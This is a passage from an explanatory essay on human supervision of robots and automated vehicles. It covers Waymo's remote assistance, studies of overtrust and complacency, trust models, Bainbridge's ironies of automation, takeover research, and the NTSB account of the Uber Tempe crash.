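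More assistants would have helped, but perhaps not in proportion to their number. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The order of the answers then matters. An assistant may tell the third car in a line to go ahead, but that car cannot move until somebody has dealt with the first. Assistants who treat every car as a separate problem have no good way of finding that first car.

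The usual fallback may not help either. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants, but a car waiting in a queue for a reply is still connected.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the need for human confirmation by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but in a large fleet they helped cause traffic jams. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. This keeps the human check but limits how many rides the company can sell when its assistants are busy. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, took the outage as evidence that governments need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance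 Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

An assistant who answers promptly can still be wrong. The best-documented case is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

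On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

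The car had done the right thing until a person intervened. Every company had assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on that assurance. The safeguard probably works better for some kinds of advice than others. If an assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car asked about something it was unsure of, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

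The reason the assistant answered "No" is not known. The senator's office raised the possibilities of a slow connection and an assistant without a US driving licence. But this assistant worked in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against using staff overseas. We also cannot judge how reliable assistants are from one error, because the companies do not publish how many questions assistants answer.

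Assistants can also help after something has gone wrong. After a Waymo braked but still hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The pupil reported minor injuries. The assistant's role began after the collision, which fits Waymo's statement that requests for assistance are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

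### A stranger steering a robot at home

Home robots raise the same question in a more private place. Some companies plan to sell humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) that do some chores on their own and others under teleoperation. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it told buyers they could schedule an employee to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. It also said operators would need the owner's approval and owners could put parts of the home off limits.

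Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked how such an arrangement would affect people's sense of agency, or the feeling of being in control. They surveyed 21 people, mostly young women recruited at an American university. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a household robot, and read about four ways of controlling it. They did not use the robot themselves, so their answers show what they expected to feel.

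The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. The table gives the model's predictions for people who did not mention trusting the third party. The 1.4 is calculated from the model's published coefficients.

| | User in charge | Third party in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts by itself | 2.5 (user programs it) | 1.5 (manufacturer programs it) |
| Someone steers it remotely | 3.4 (user steers) | 1.4 (hired operator steers) |

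When the user was in charge, making the robot autonomous lowered the rating by about 0.9. Putting a third party in charge of a remotely steered robot lowered it by 2. Once a third party was in charge, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. People seem to have cared more about whose wishes the robot followed than about whether a person had to steer it.

The descriptions may have exaggerated the gap. The hired operator could "log in anytime the robot is on", which would worry many people who wouldn't object to scheduled sessions. The robot that learned from its user also came with a controller for taking over, so users could do more than program it. The survey did not include a teleoperated robot that requires the owner's approval for every session, which might have scored considerably better.

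Among participants whose comments expressed trust in the third-party operator, the predicted rating for the remotely steered robot rose from 1.4 to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they programmed themselves.

Participants also ranked the four robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they tended to prefer the robots that acted by themselves, and over a third mentioned security or trust. One did not want a stranger to see her packages and possibly her address. But for feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, some wanted a human operator if they could not steer the robot themselves. One compared this to hiring a pet sitter, and another thought a person behind the robot would make the mother less lonely. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

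### One robot with two descriptions

In the survey, people knew who was in charge. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, a 2025 experiment by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, changed only what people believed about who controlled a physical robot. The researchers invited 33 people to a house where Pepper, a robot with a humanlike upper body, asked for help looking after a friend's cat. They told 16 participants that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, an experimenter controlled it in both groups.

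The robot Pepper asked each participant to show an identity document, fill the cat's bowls, play Sudoku and dance. The request to fill the water bowl tested how far people would follow the robot, because Pepper recommended a clear liquid from a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution".

The two groups behaved similarly. In the autonomous group, 13 of 16 people showed their documents, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group. Thirteen people in the autonomous group filled the bowl, as did 11 in the other. None of the differences in behaviour was statistically significant. People rated the supposedly autonomous robot as more sincere (6.36 versus 5.16 on an eight-point scale). They also rated it slightly higher for capability, reliability and ethics, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

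The sincerity result is fragile too. The researchers tested four aspects of trust, and none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The groups differed in more than what they believed. The people who heard about the operator also saw the control room, an experimenter interrupted them before each task to adjust the robot, and they scored higher on conscientiousness. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect on trust or behaviour.

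Still, a robot that says "I can help you with that" could plausibly seem less sincere when the listener knows that somebody next door is choosing its words. If so, a manufacturer would gain a little goodwill by hiding its operators. The experiment produced no evidence that hiding them would make people more obedient, though most participants did what the robot asked anyway, perhaps because they felt this was their role in a study.

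### Reassurance and false impressions

Having a person who can step in can be a good reason to trust a robot more. If a robotaxi gets stuck, having someone who can suggest a way out is better than waiting for a tow truck, and the survey suggests that some people would welcome a human operator for tasks that involve company or care. But the reassurance is justified only if the person is available and has enough power to help. A rider who knows that Waymo has remote assistants may think one of them is watching her car, but they respond to requests and do not monitor the traffic around it.

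People can also make the opposite mistake and credit the software with an operator's skill. Suppose a guest watches a humanoid robot unload delicate glasses, unaware that an employee is steering it. He may then overtrust the robot and let it pick up a hot pan after the employee has logged off. Product names can encourage this mistake. The senator's office criticises Tesla for selling a driver-assistance system as "Full Self-Driving" although it requires constant human supervision.

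Privacy is a stronger objection in a home than in a taxi. An assistant who checks a cabin for litter sees a space the company owns, whereas an operator who fetches medicine may see who is ill and what they take. Blurring the picture could help, but it also removes details the operator may need to work safely. Telling the owner about the operator helps her decide what to keep out of view. This doesn't help a visitor unless the robot also signals that someone is connected, and even then he has not agreed to the arrangement.

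On balance, the case for telling users about remote staff is strong, even if some trust the robot less as a result. The evidence for such a loss is weak, and people who do not know about the staff cannot judge the robot's abilities or protect their privacy. A general statement that humans sometimes help is not enough, however, because it could describe a car that needs advice once a month or one that needs it at every other junction. (Who has to answer for bad advice is a separate legal question.)

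Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most of them before anyone replies. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the number alone, but the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

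## Why do people come to trust robots they have never checked?

A passenger who cannot find out how often remote staff correct a robotaxi has to judge it mainly from her own rides. If twenty rides go well, she may stop watching the road on the twenty-first. She still knows nothing about the software, and those rides may not have included the situation the car handles worst.

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) explains why this kind of trust tends to become excessive. A machine nearly always works because it mostly operates in the ordinary conditions it was designed for. Each success raises the user's trust a little. Eventually she trusts the machine enough to use it where it is likely to fail, such as a car's autopilot on a winding mountain road.

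Trust also grew with use in an experiment with a simulated rescue robot. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 operators completed the same search five times, switching between a joystick and autonomous navigation. Their trust rose more when the robot could also switch modes itself. But the operators also got better at the task, so some of their growing trust may reflect their own skill.

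A robot's manner can raise trust without any improvement in results. In Heron and Lau's *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a small pilot study with a physical robot, some participants solved puzzles with a robot that offered encouragement and help when they seemed stuck. Others had a robot that gave little help unless they asked. Participants trusted the encouraging robot more, although the two groups did not reliably differ in how accurately they solved the puzzles. (Some participants dropped out, so the assignment to groups was not fully random.)

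### Four weeks with a cat feeder

To study how trust builds, Ullrich and his co-authors asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they chose between a jungle trip, with entertaining videos, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

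| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Mean number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died. Participants checked about eight times on average in the first three weeks, and they saw the result of a feeding only on the days they checked. Their trust was therefore based on far fewer than 21 observed feedings, though finding the cat alive also gave them some evidence about the days in between. People who rely on a machine instead of checking it collect less evidence about it.

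Before the trip, participants had also watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly. Those who saw it done badly started with a trust of 3.5, and the others with 6.5. After one faultless week, the two groups' trust was 6.8 and 7.6. The bad demonstration did not significantly reduce cat deaths (52% against 64%), although a larger study might have found a difference. Customer reviews had even less effect. Good ones raised trust slightly before the trip, but the difference disappeared within a week.

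The researchers acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, since anyone would trust a machine with such a good record. They reply that real failures are also rare and affect individual users, so most people's good experience does not reflect the risk. A more serious limitation is that no real cat was in danger. People might check more often on a pet they love. The participants who owned a pet, about 47 of them, lost slightly fewer cats, but the difference was not significant.

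The timing of the checks was also a problem, not just their number. Participants made about 11 checks each over the four weeks. Checking every second day would have taken 14 checks and saved every cat, no matter how much its owner trusted the robot.

### Following a robot through smoke

People lost trust in the cat feeder when it failed. In a better-known experiment, people followed a physical robot even though they had just seen it make mistakes.

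Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some cases it first led them into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice. After the conference room door was closed, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had originally come in by.

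*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier. The team then tried other failures with a few more volunteers. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

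However, the volunteers who followed the robot may have been relying on something other than the robot. They knew they were in a university experiment, so they could assume that nobody would lead them into a real fire. Wagner (2021), one of the researchers on the 2016 experiment, acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that this knowledge makes it difficult to fake an emergency convincingly, and that an unconvincing emergency leaves the validity of the data uncertain. Volunteers who did believe in the fire may have trusted the building's managers, who would presumably not put an emergency robot in a corridor without programming it with the locations of the exits.

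The same team had found a different result in an online experiment. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people had to escape a simulated maze within a time limit and could choose a robot guide. A single failure significantly reduced trust. After the smoke experiment, the researchers suggested that time pressure in a realistic emergency may lead people to see the robot as an authority figure. That is possible, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. For instance, participants in the maze decided whether to use the guide before they set off, whereas in the corridor the robot was already pointing the way.

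Wagner also reports a later virtual evacuation in which some participants saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit.

| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

A robot's earlier mistake made a much larger difference to whether participants followed it when they could follow a crowd instead. They had apparently noticed and remembered the mistake, but most still followed the robot when they had nobody else to follow. The way robots guided people also mattered. When robots stayed in place and pointed people on to the next robot, no more than 27% followed, even with no mistake and no crowd.

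There is little independent replication. Wagner knew of only one physical robot that another group had tested on people in an evacuation experiment, and about 12% of them followed it. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) write in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that it is also still unclear how the decision to follow depends on the kind of emergency, how human the robot looks and people's general attitude to automation.

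*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a 2023 virtual-reality experiment designed to address the objection that participants may be trusting the experimenters rather than the robot. The robot tells participants that a separate program decides what happens in the simulation. They practise exploring on their own and learn that they can leave by any exit. A simulated gunman then attacks, and the robot tries to lead them away from the nearest exits and towards him. In a comparison group the robot shuts down, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers say that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in the physical studies, but the article does not report how many followed the robot.

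The evidence therefore suggests that many people will follow a robot they know has made a mistake if they are under pressure and have no better source of advice. It does not show that people will follow a robot in every situation.

### Complacency and competing tasks

In everyday use, people often stop checking a machine because they have other things to do. Automation researchers call this complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little to catch its failures.

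The classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), used a computer-based flight simulation rather than a robot. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The first group missed far more of the system's failures. When participants had only the engine to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

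Complacency thus seems to depend heavily on what else a person has to do. An operator who supervises ten delivery robots may overlook a failure that she would easily catch if she were watching only one. (Watching for a long time also erodes awareness and skill, which is a separate problem.)

Checking a reliable machine less often can also be sensible. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trips and a failure only delays a grocery delivery, watching every trip would waste the operator's time. If a failure could injure a cyclist, the same failure rate might justify much closer supervision. We can call an operator complacent only after comparing how often she checks with how often the robot fails and how much harm a failure does.

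Ullrich and colleagues consider building small, harmless failures into machines so that users stay alert. Their example is a coffee machine that regularly pours too much water. The 1993 result gives this idea some support, since people monitored better when reliability varied. But the researchers doubt that it would be practical, because such failures annoy users and damage the maker's reputation. A harmless mistake would be even harder to find for a robot that crosses roads.

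### Calculating trust from successes and failures

Several researchers have tried to describe the growth of trust mathematically. Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Trust is represented by a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability, and its average is

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. If both weights are 1, the model is the standard Bayesian method for estimating how often something succeeds. If failures have a larger weight, trust falls faster than it rises.

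Suppose an operator starts with α = 5 and β = 5, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

| What happens | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meets the robot | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 15 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Nine more successes | 24 | 8 | 0.75 |

It takes nine successes to make up for one failure, although a failure counts only three times as much as a success. But a failure matters less as the record gets longer. After 100 successes, trust would be about 0.95, and one failure would lower it only to 0.93.

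Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a different kind of model. In its simplest form, the next level of trust is a fraction of the current level plus a multiple of the robot's latest performance, with a further term for the environment. These numbers differ for good and bad performance, so trust can again fall faster than it rises. But the effect of old experience fades, so a long record protects trust from a new failure less than it does in Guo and Yang's model. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to data from 51 people supervising a simulated robot search for survivors.

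The cat feeder example suggests that a good record does not always do much to protect trust when a robot fails. With the weights in the table, 21 successes followed by three failures would leave trust at 0.65, but the participants' trust fell to 3.4 out of 10. The outcome probably mattered, since the failures killed most of the cats, and the model gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is.

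Both models describe how much people trust a robot, not how much they should. In Guo and Yang's model, trust would rise just as fast if all the robot's successes had been on easy tasks.

### What thirty faultless trials prove

Suppose a robot has crossed a road 30 times without a mistake. If its true chance of failure on each crossing is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>30</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, we set that chance equal to 5%:

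(1 − p)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

A robot that fails on 9.5% of crossings would still complete 30 in a row without a failure one time in twenty. A perfect record of 30 crossings therefore cannot rule out a failure rate that high with the usual 95% confidence, although it does not show that such a rate is probable. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves possible at that confidence level.

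| Faultless trials | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to the average number of checks the cat owners made in three weeks. Even the last row is not very reassuring for a failure that could kill somebody. A robot that makes 20 crossings a day would take five months to complete 3,000, and a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about seven failures a year.

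The calculation is valid only if the trials are alike. The delivery robot introduced earlier succeeded in 999 of 1,000 crossings on dry roads but only 950 of 1,000 in the rain. Thirty dry crossings are therefore almost no evidence of how it performs in the rain. Even in a test of 30 crossings in the rain, the robot would complete all 30 about one time in five.

The trials must also be independent, so that one result does not change the chance of the next. Thirty crossings of the same quiet street in one afternoon are weaker evidence than 30 on different streets and days, because whatever made the first one easy probably made the others easy too. Failures can also cluster. A jammed feeder, for example, is likely to stay jammed the next day.

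A software update can break the assumption that the trials are alike, because the robot may behave differently afterwards. If the maker can show that the update changes only the colour of a light, the old record still counts. If the maker has retrained a learned policy, showing which behaviour has stayed the same is much harder, since training can change weights throughout the network. A cautious owner would have to start counting again from zero, but she may not know that there has been an update.

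A company can collect trials much faster than any customer can. If a thousand robots each make 20 crossings a day, the company gets 20,000 results daily, which is enough to detect fairly rare failures soon after an update. But an update can also give every robot the same fault at once.

### Why people trust lifts and aircraft

Relying on a machine without understanding it is often reasonable, and modern life would hardly be possible otherwise. Few people inspect a lift before they step into it, for example, and it would be odd to say they all trust it too much. But lift passengers have better evidence that the lift is safe than their own uneventful rides, even if they never think about it.

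Engineers have tested the lift under loads and faults that she will probably never experience, and inspectors return to examine it. A regulator has to certify an aircraft type before it carries passengers and approve significant changes to its design. Airlines and crews also report incidents, including near misses, which passengers who didn't notice them would count as safe flights. If investigators find a dangerous fault, the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type.

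These arrangements make up for the main weaknesses of personal experience. Testing can concentrate on rare and difficult cases, and incident reporting combines the experience of people who will never meet. Certification gives someone the power to keep a machine out of service until its maker has produced the required evidence. All of them can fail, and a certificate's reliability depends on the tests behind it.

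Robots often look as official as a lift without having comparable oversight. A person in a smoky corridor might reasonably think that nobody would install an emergency robot without testing it, and in a well-regulated building she could be right. Robotaxis do have some oversight. For example, the NTSB investigated the school bus case in Austin. But outsiders cannot count near misses as long as companies keep the number of remote interventions secret.

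The 2016 paper on the smoke experiment proposed a demanding standard. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, it concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. No finite number of trials can prove that a robot works perfectly, and a robot can signal only the faults that it or somebody else detects. (Winning back trust after a failure is a different task again.)

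Wagner suggests testing evacuation robots every year, like other emergency equipment, and deploying them only after the developer has shown that they will do no harm. Annual tests may be enough for a machine that stays the same between inspections, but a robot that receives new software every month would spend most of the year running versions no inspector had tested. It would need a new test after each update that could affect its safety.

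## Why does a person who only watches a robot take over badly?

A robot's maker can send it out with a person watching even when nobody has thoroughly tested its newest software. This only works if the person takes over well on the rare occasions when she has to. Research on automation since the 1980s suggests that even a skilled, conscientious person often won't, because watching takes away much of what she needs to take over.

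### Four steps in a few seconds

Suppose our delivery robot is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. The operator must first notice that it hasn't slowed down. Then she must work out why, since it may have failed to detect the cyclist or may be about to brake anyway. Next she must choose between stopping it, which could leave it in the cyclist's path, and driving it on. She must then act before the cyclist arrives.

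A person who is fairly likely to succeed at each step is much less likely to succeed at all three. Say she notices 90% of such problems, diagnoses 90% of those she notices, and chooses well in 90% of those she diagnoses. She then gets through all three steps in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and she may still act too late. If a better alarm raised her chance of noticing to 99%, the total would rise only to 80%.

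The delay matters more at higher speeds, so a supervisor could be quick enough for a delivery robot but much too slow for a faster vehicle. A delivery robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second covers 4.5 metres during a three-second takeover. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph) covers 45 metres in the same time, and then needs roughly another 15 metres to stop if it brakes hard.

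Takeover time also depends on when we start and stop the clock. If the machine sounds an alarm, we can start there. Without an alarm, we start when the hazard becomes visible, and most of the takeover time may pass before the person watching notices the hazard. Her first touch of the controls is the easiest end point to record, but a driver can grab the wheel before she knows which way to turn it.

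### Why the leftover tasks are the hardest

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known explanation of bad takeovers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft. She argues that designers who want to remove an unreliable human operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to handle abnormal situations, which usually call for more skill than normal running. But the machine now does the normal running, which was how the operator used to practise.

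Physical skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge writes that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. The operator then also has trouble telling whether the overshoot comes from a fault in the plant or from her own lack of practice, and correcting it adds to her work when she can least handle more.

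The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A Waymo remote assistant, who may see a different car with each request, answers within seconds. Answering a request is a much narrower task than running a plant, but the assistant may not know the right answer if it depends on what happened a minute earlier.

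Watching a machine where almost nothing happens is also very hard. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, says that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

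Even a fully alert person cannot verify each of a computer's decisions in real time, because companies install computers to decide faster, or weigh more factors, than a person can. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This is obvious for a learned policy that issues several movements a second.

Bainbridge recommends regular practice, either with the real controls for part of each shift or in a simulator. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they hardly ever intervene. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The same could happen at a delivery company whose first supervisors used to drive the robots by joystick.

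Operators can restore their skill through practice, but they can't learn from it what the robot was doing ten seconds ago. Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds must be automatic. She thinks nobody should build the system if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### What experiments found when the automation stopped

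*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument, not an experiment. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of that argument in the laboratory, using a computer-based navigation task rather than a robot. Participants made decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices, and the researchers varied how much it decided. When the program failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide for themselves.

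The researchers concluded that people lose awareness mainly because they stop working through the problem and only follow the program's results. The participants had no second task, so competing work cannot explain this loss, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants who kept some part in the decisions did better than those who left everything to the program, and for years many designers took this as a reason to prefer medium levels of automation.

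Later experiments gave conflicting results. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) therefore combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original articles reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

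To compare two rankings, they used a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of versions and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares robots with low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If people take over best from the low version and worst from the high one, they do worse with the more automated robot in all three pairs, and τ is −1. If they take over best from the low version but worst from the medium one, they do worse with the more automated robot in two pairs and better in one, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. A value of 0 means that the rankings neither agree nor disagree overall.

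The table gives the average across experiments. A one-tailed p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference.

| What the researchers ranked | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
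| Workload people reported | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

More automation thus went with better results while the machine worked and worse results when it stopped working. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The benefit during routine operation is clear. The result for situation awareness is only just significant at the usual .05 level, and the result for workload is not significant. The published p-value for workload also looks too low, since its t-value (−1.284, from 12 experiments) gives a p of about .11.

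These figures measure how consistently the order held, but not how much worse people became. A τ of −1 could mean a delay of half a second or half a minute. The breakdowns were also complete, so participants had to do the whole task by hand. A mistake is probably harder to catch when the robot keeps working with no sign of trouble.

One of the 18 experiments apparently involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with different stages of automation. The meta-analysis lists the strongest possible correlations for their experiment, 1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness, but no figure for performance after a breakdown.

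### The step from advice to action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the harm from automation becomes much larger. They selected six experiments that compared automation that went no further than analyzing information with automation that also selected actions. In these experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was .68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.90.

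In our example, the boundary lies between software that outlines a child near the kerb and software that recommends "wait". An operator who sees only the outline still has to decide what to do, so she has to keep track of the traffic and the gaps in it, whereas she can click "approve" on a recommendation without doing this. The researchers suggest that choosing actions themselves helps operators maintain the awareness they need to take over.

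The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both. The boundary is therefore a plausible idea that needs independent tests. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks, which casts doubt on the older advice to choose a medium level. It recommends instead that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences.

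### Do trained professionals suffer from it too?

The main objection, made by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, mostly in laboratory tasks. One of the other four used military staff who were not doing a job they were trained for. Most of the correlations in these four experiments were zero, and in one of them routine performance even got worse as automation increased.

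That is a fair criticism of how far the results generalise, but it doesn't show that experts take over well. Only one of the four experiments measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation, which is very little evidence for either side.

The two critics have worked on nuclear control rooms for many years, and the slides for their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list simulator studies going back to 1997. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and the researchers found no effect on workload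 or on performance during failures.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer support kept working. This is a bit like studying takeovers from a driverless car by puncturing a tyre while the driving software keeps running. Software might well help people deal with a fault elsewhere in the system, but they would still have trouble if the software itself failed.

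Their criticism of the awareness measure is also strong. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but a well-trained operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect an effect. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

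The reply shows that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test, but it offers no new data on experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. For robots, much depends on the supervisor's training. Licensed reactor operators have long professional training, while the supervisor in the Tempe crash described below had a three-week course and some refresher classes, so she may have been closer to the students than to the reactor crews.

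### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel of the vehicle, a Volvo, to supervise Uber's experimental driving system. The table combines the system's records with the video of the operator, both from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

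| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
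| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but did not identify her correctly. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators regularly encountered such people and had trained for them.

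Uber had added the one-second delay because the system sometimes detected emergencies that didn't exist, and braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent a crash without exceeding a limit Uber had set below the car's full braking ability. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

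The operator's phone streamed a television show for the entire trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

A handoff on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, went better. The system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 44 mph, a car covers about 59 metres in three seconds, and at the braking rate the police measured for this road, it needs another 21 metres or so to stop. To prevent the crash with a three-second takeover, she would have needed a warning about 80 metres away, just over four seconds before impact. At that point the system had classified the pedestrian as a stationary vehicle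 outside its path, so nothing would have triggered a warning.

### The missing safeguards

Other safeguards could have made up for a distracted operator, but Uber had removed or neglected several of them. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

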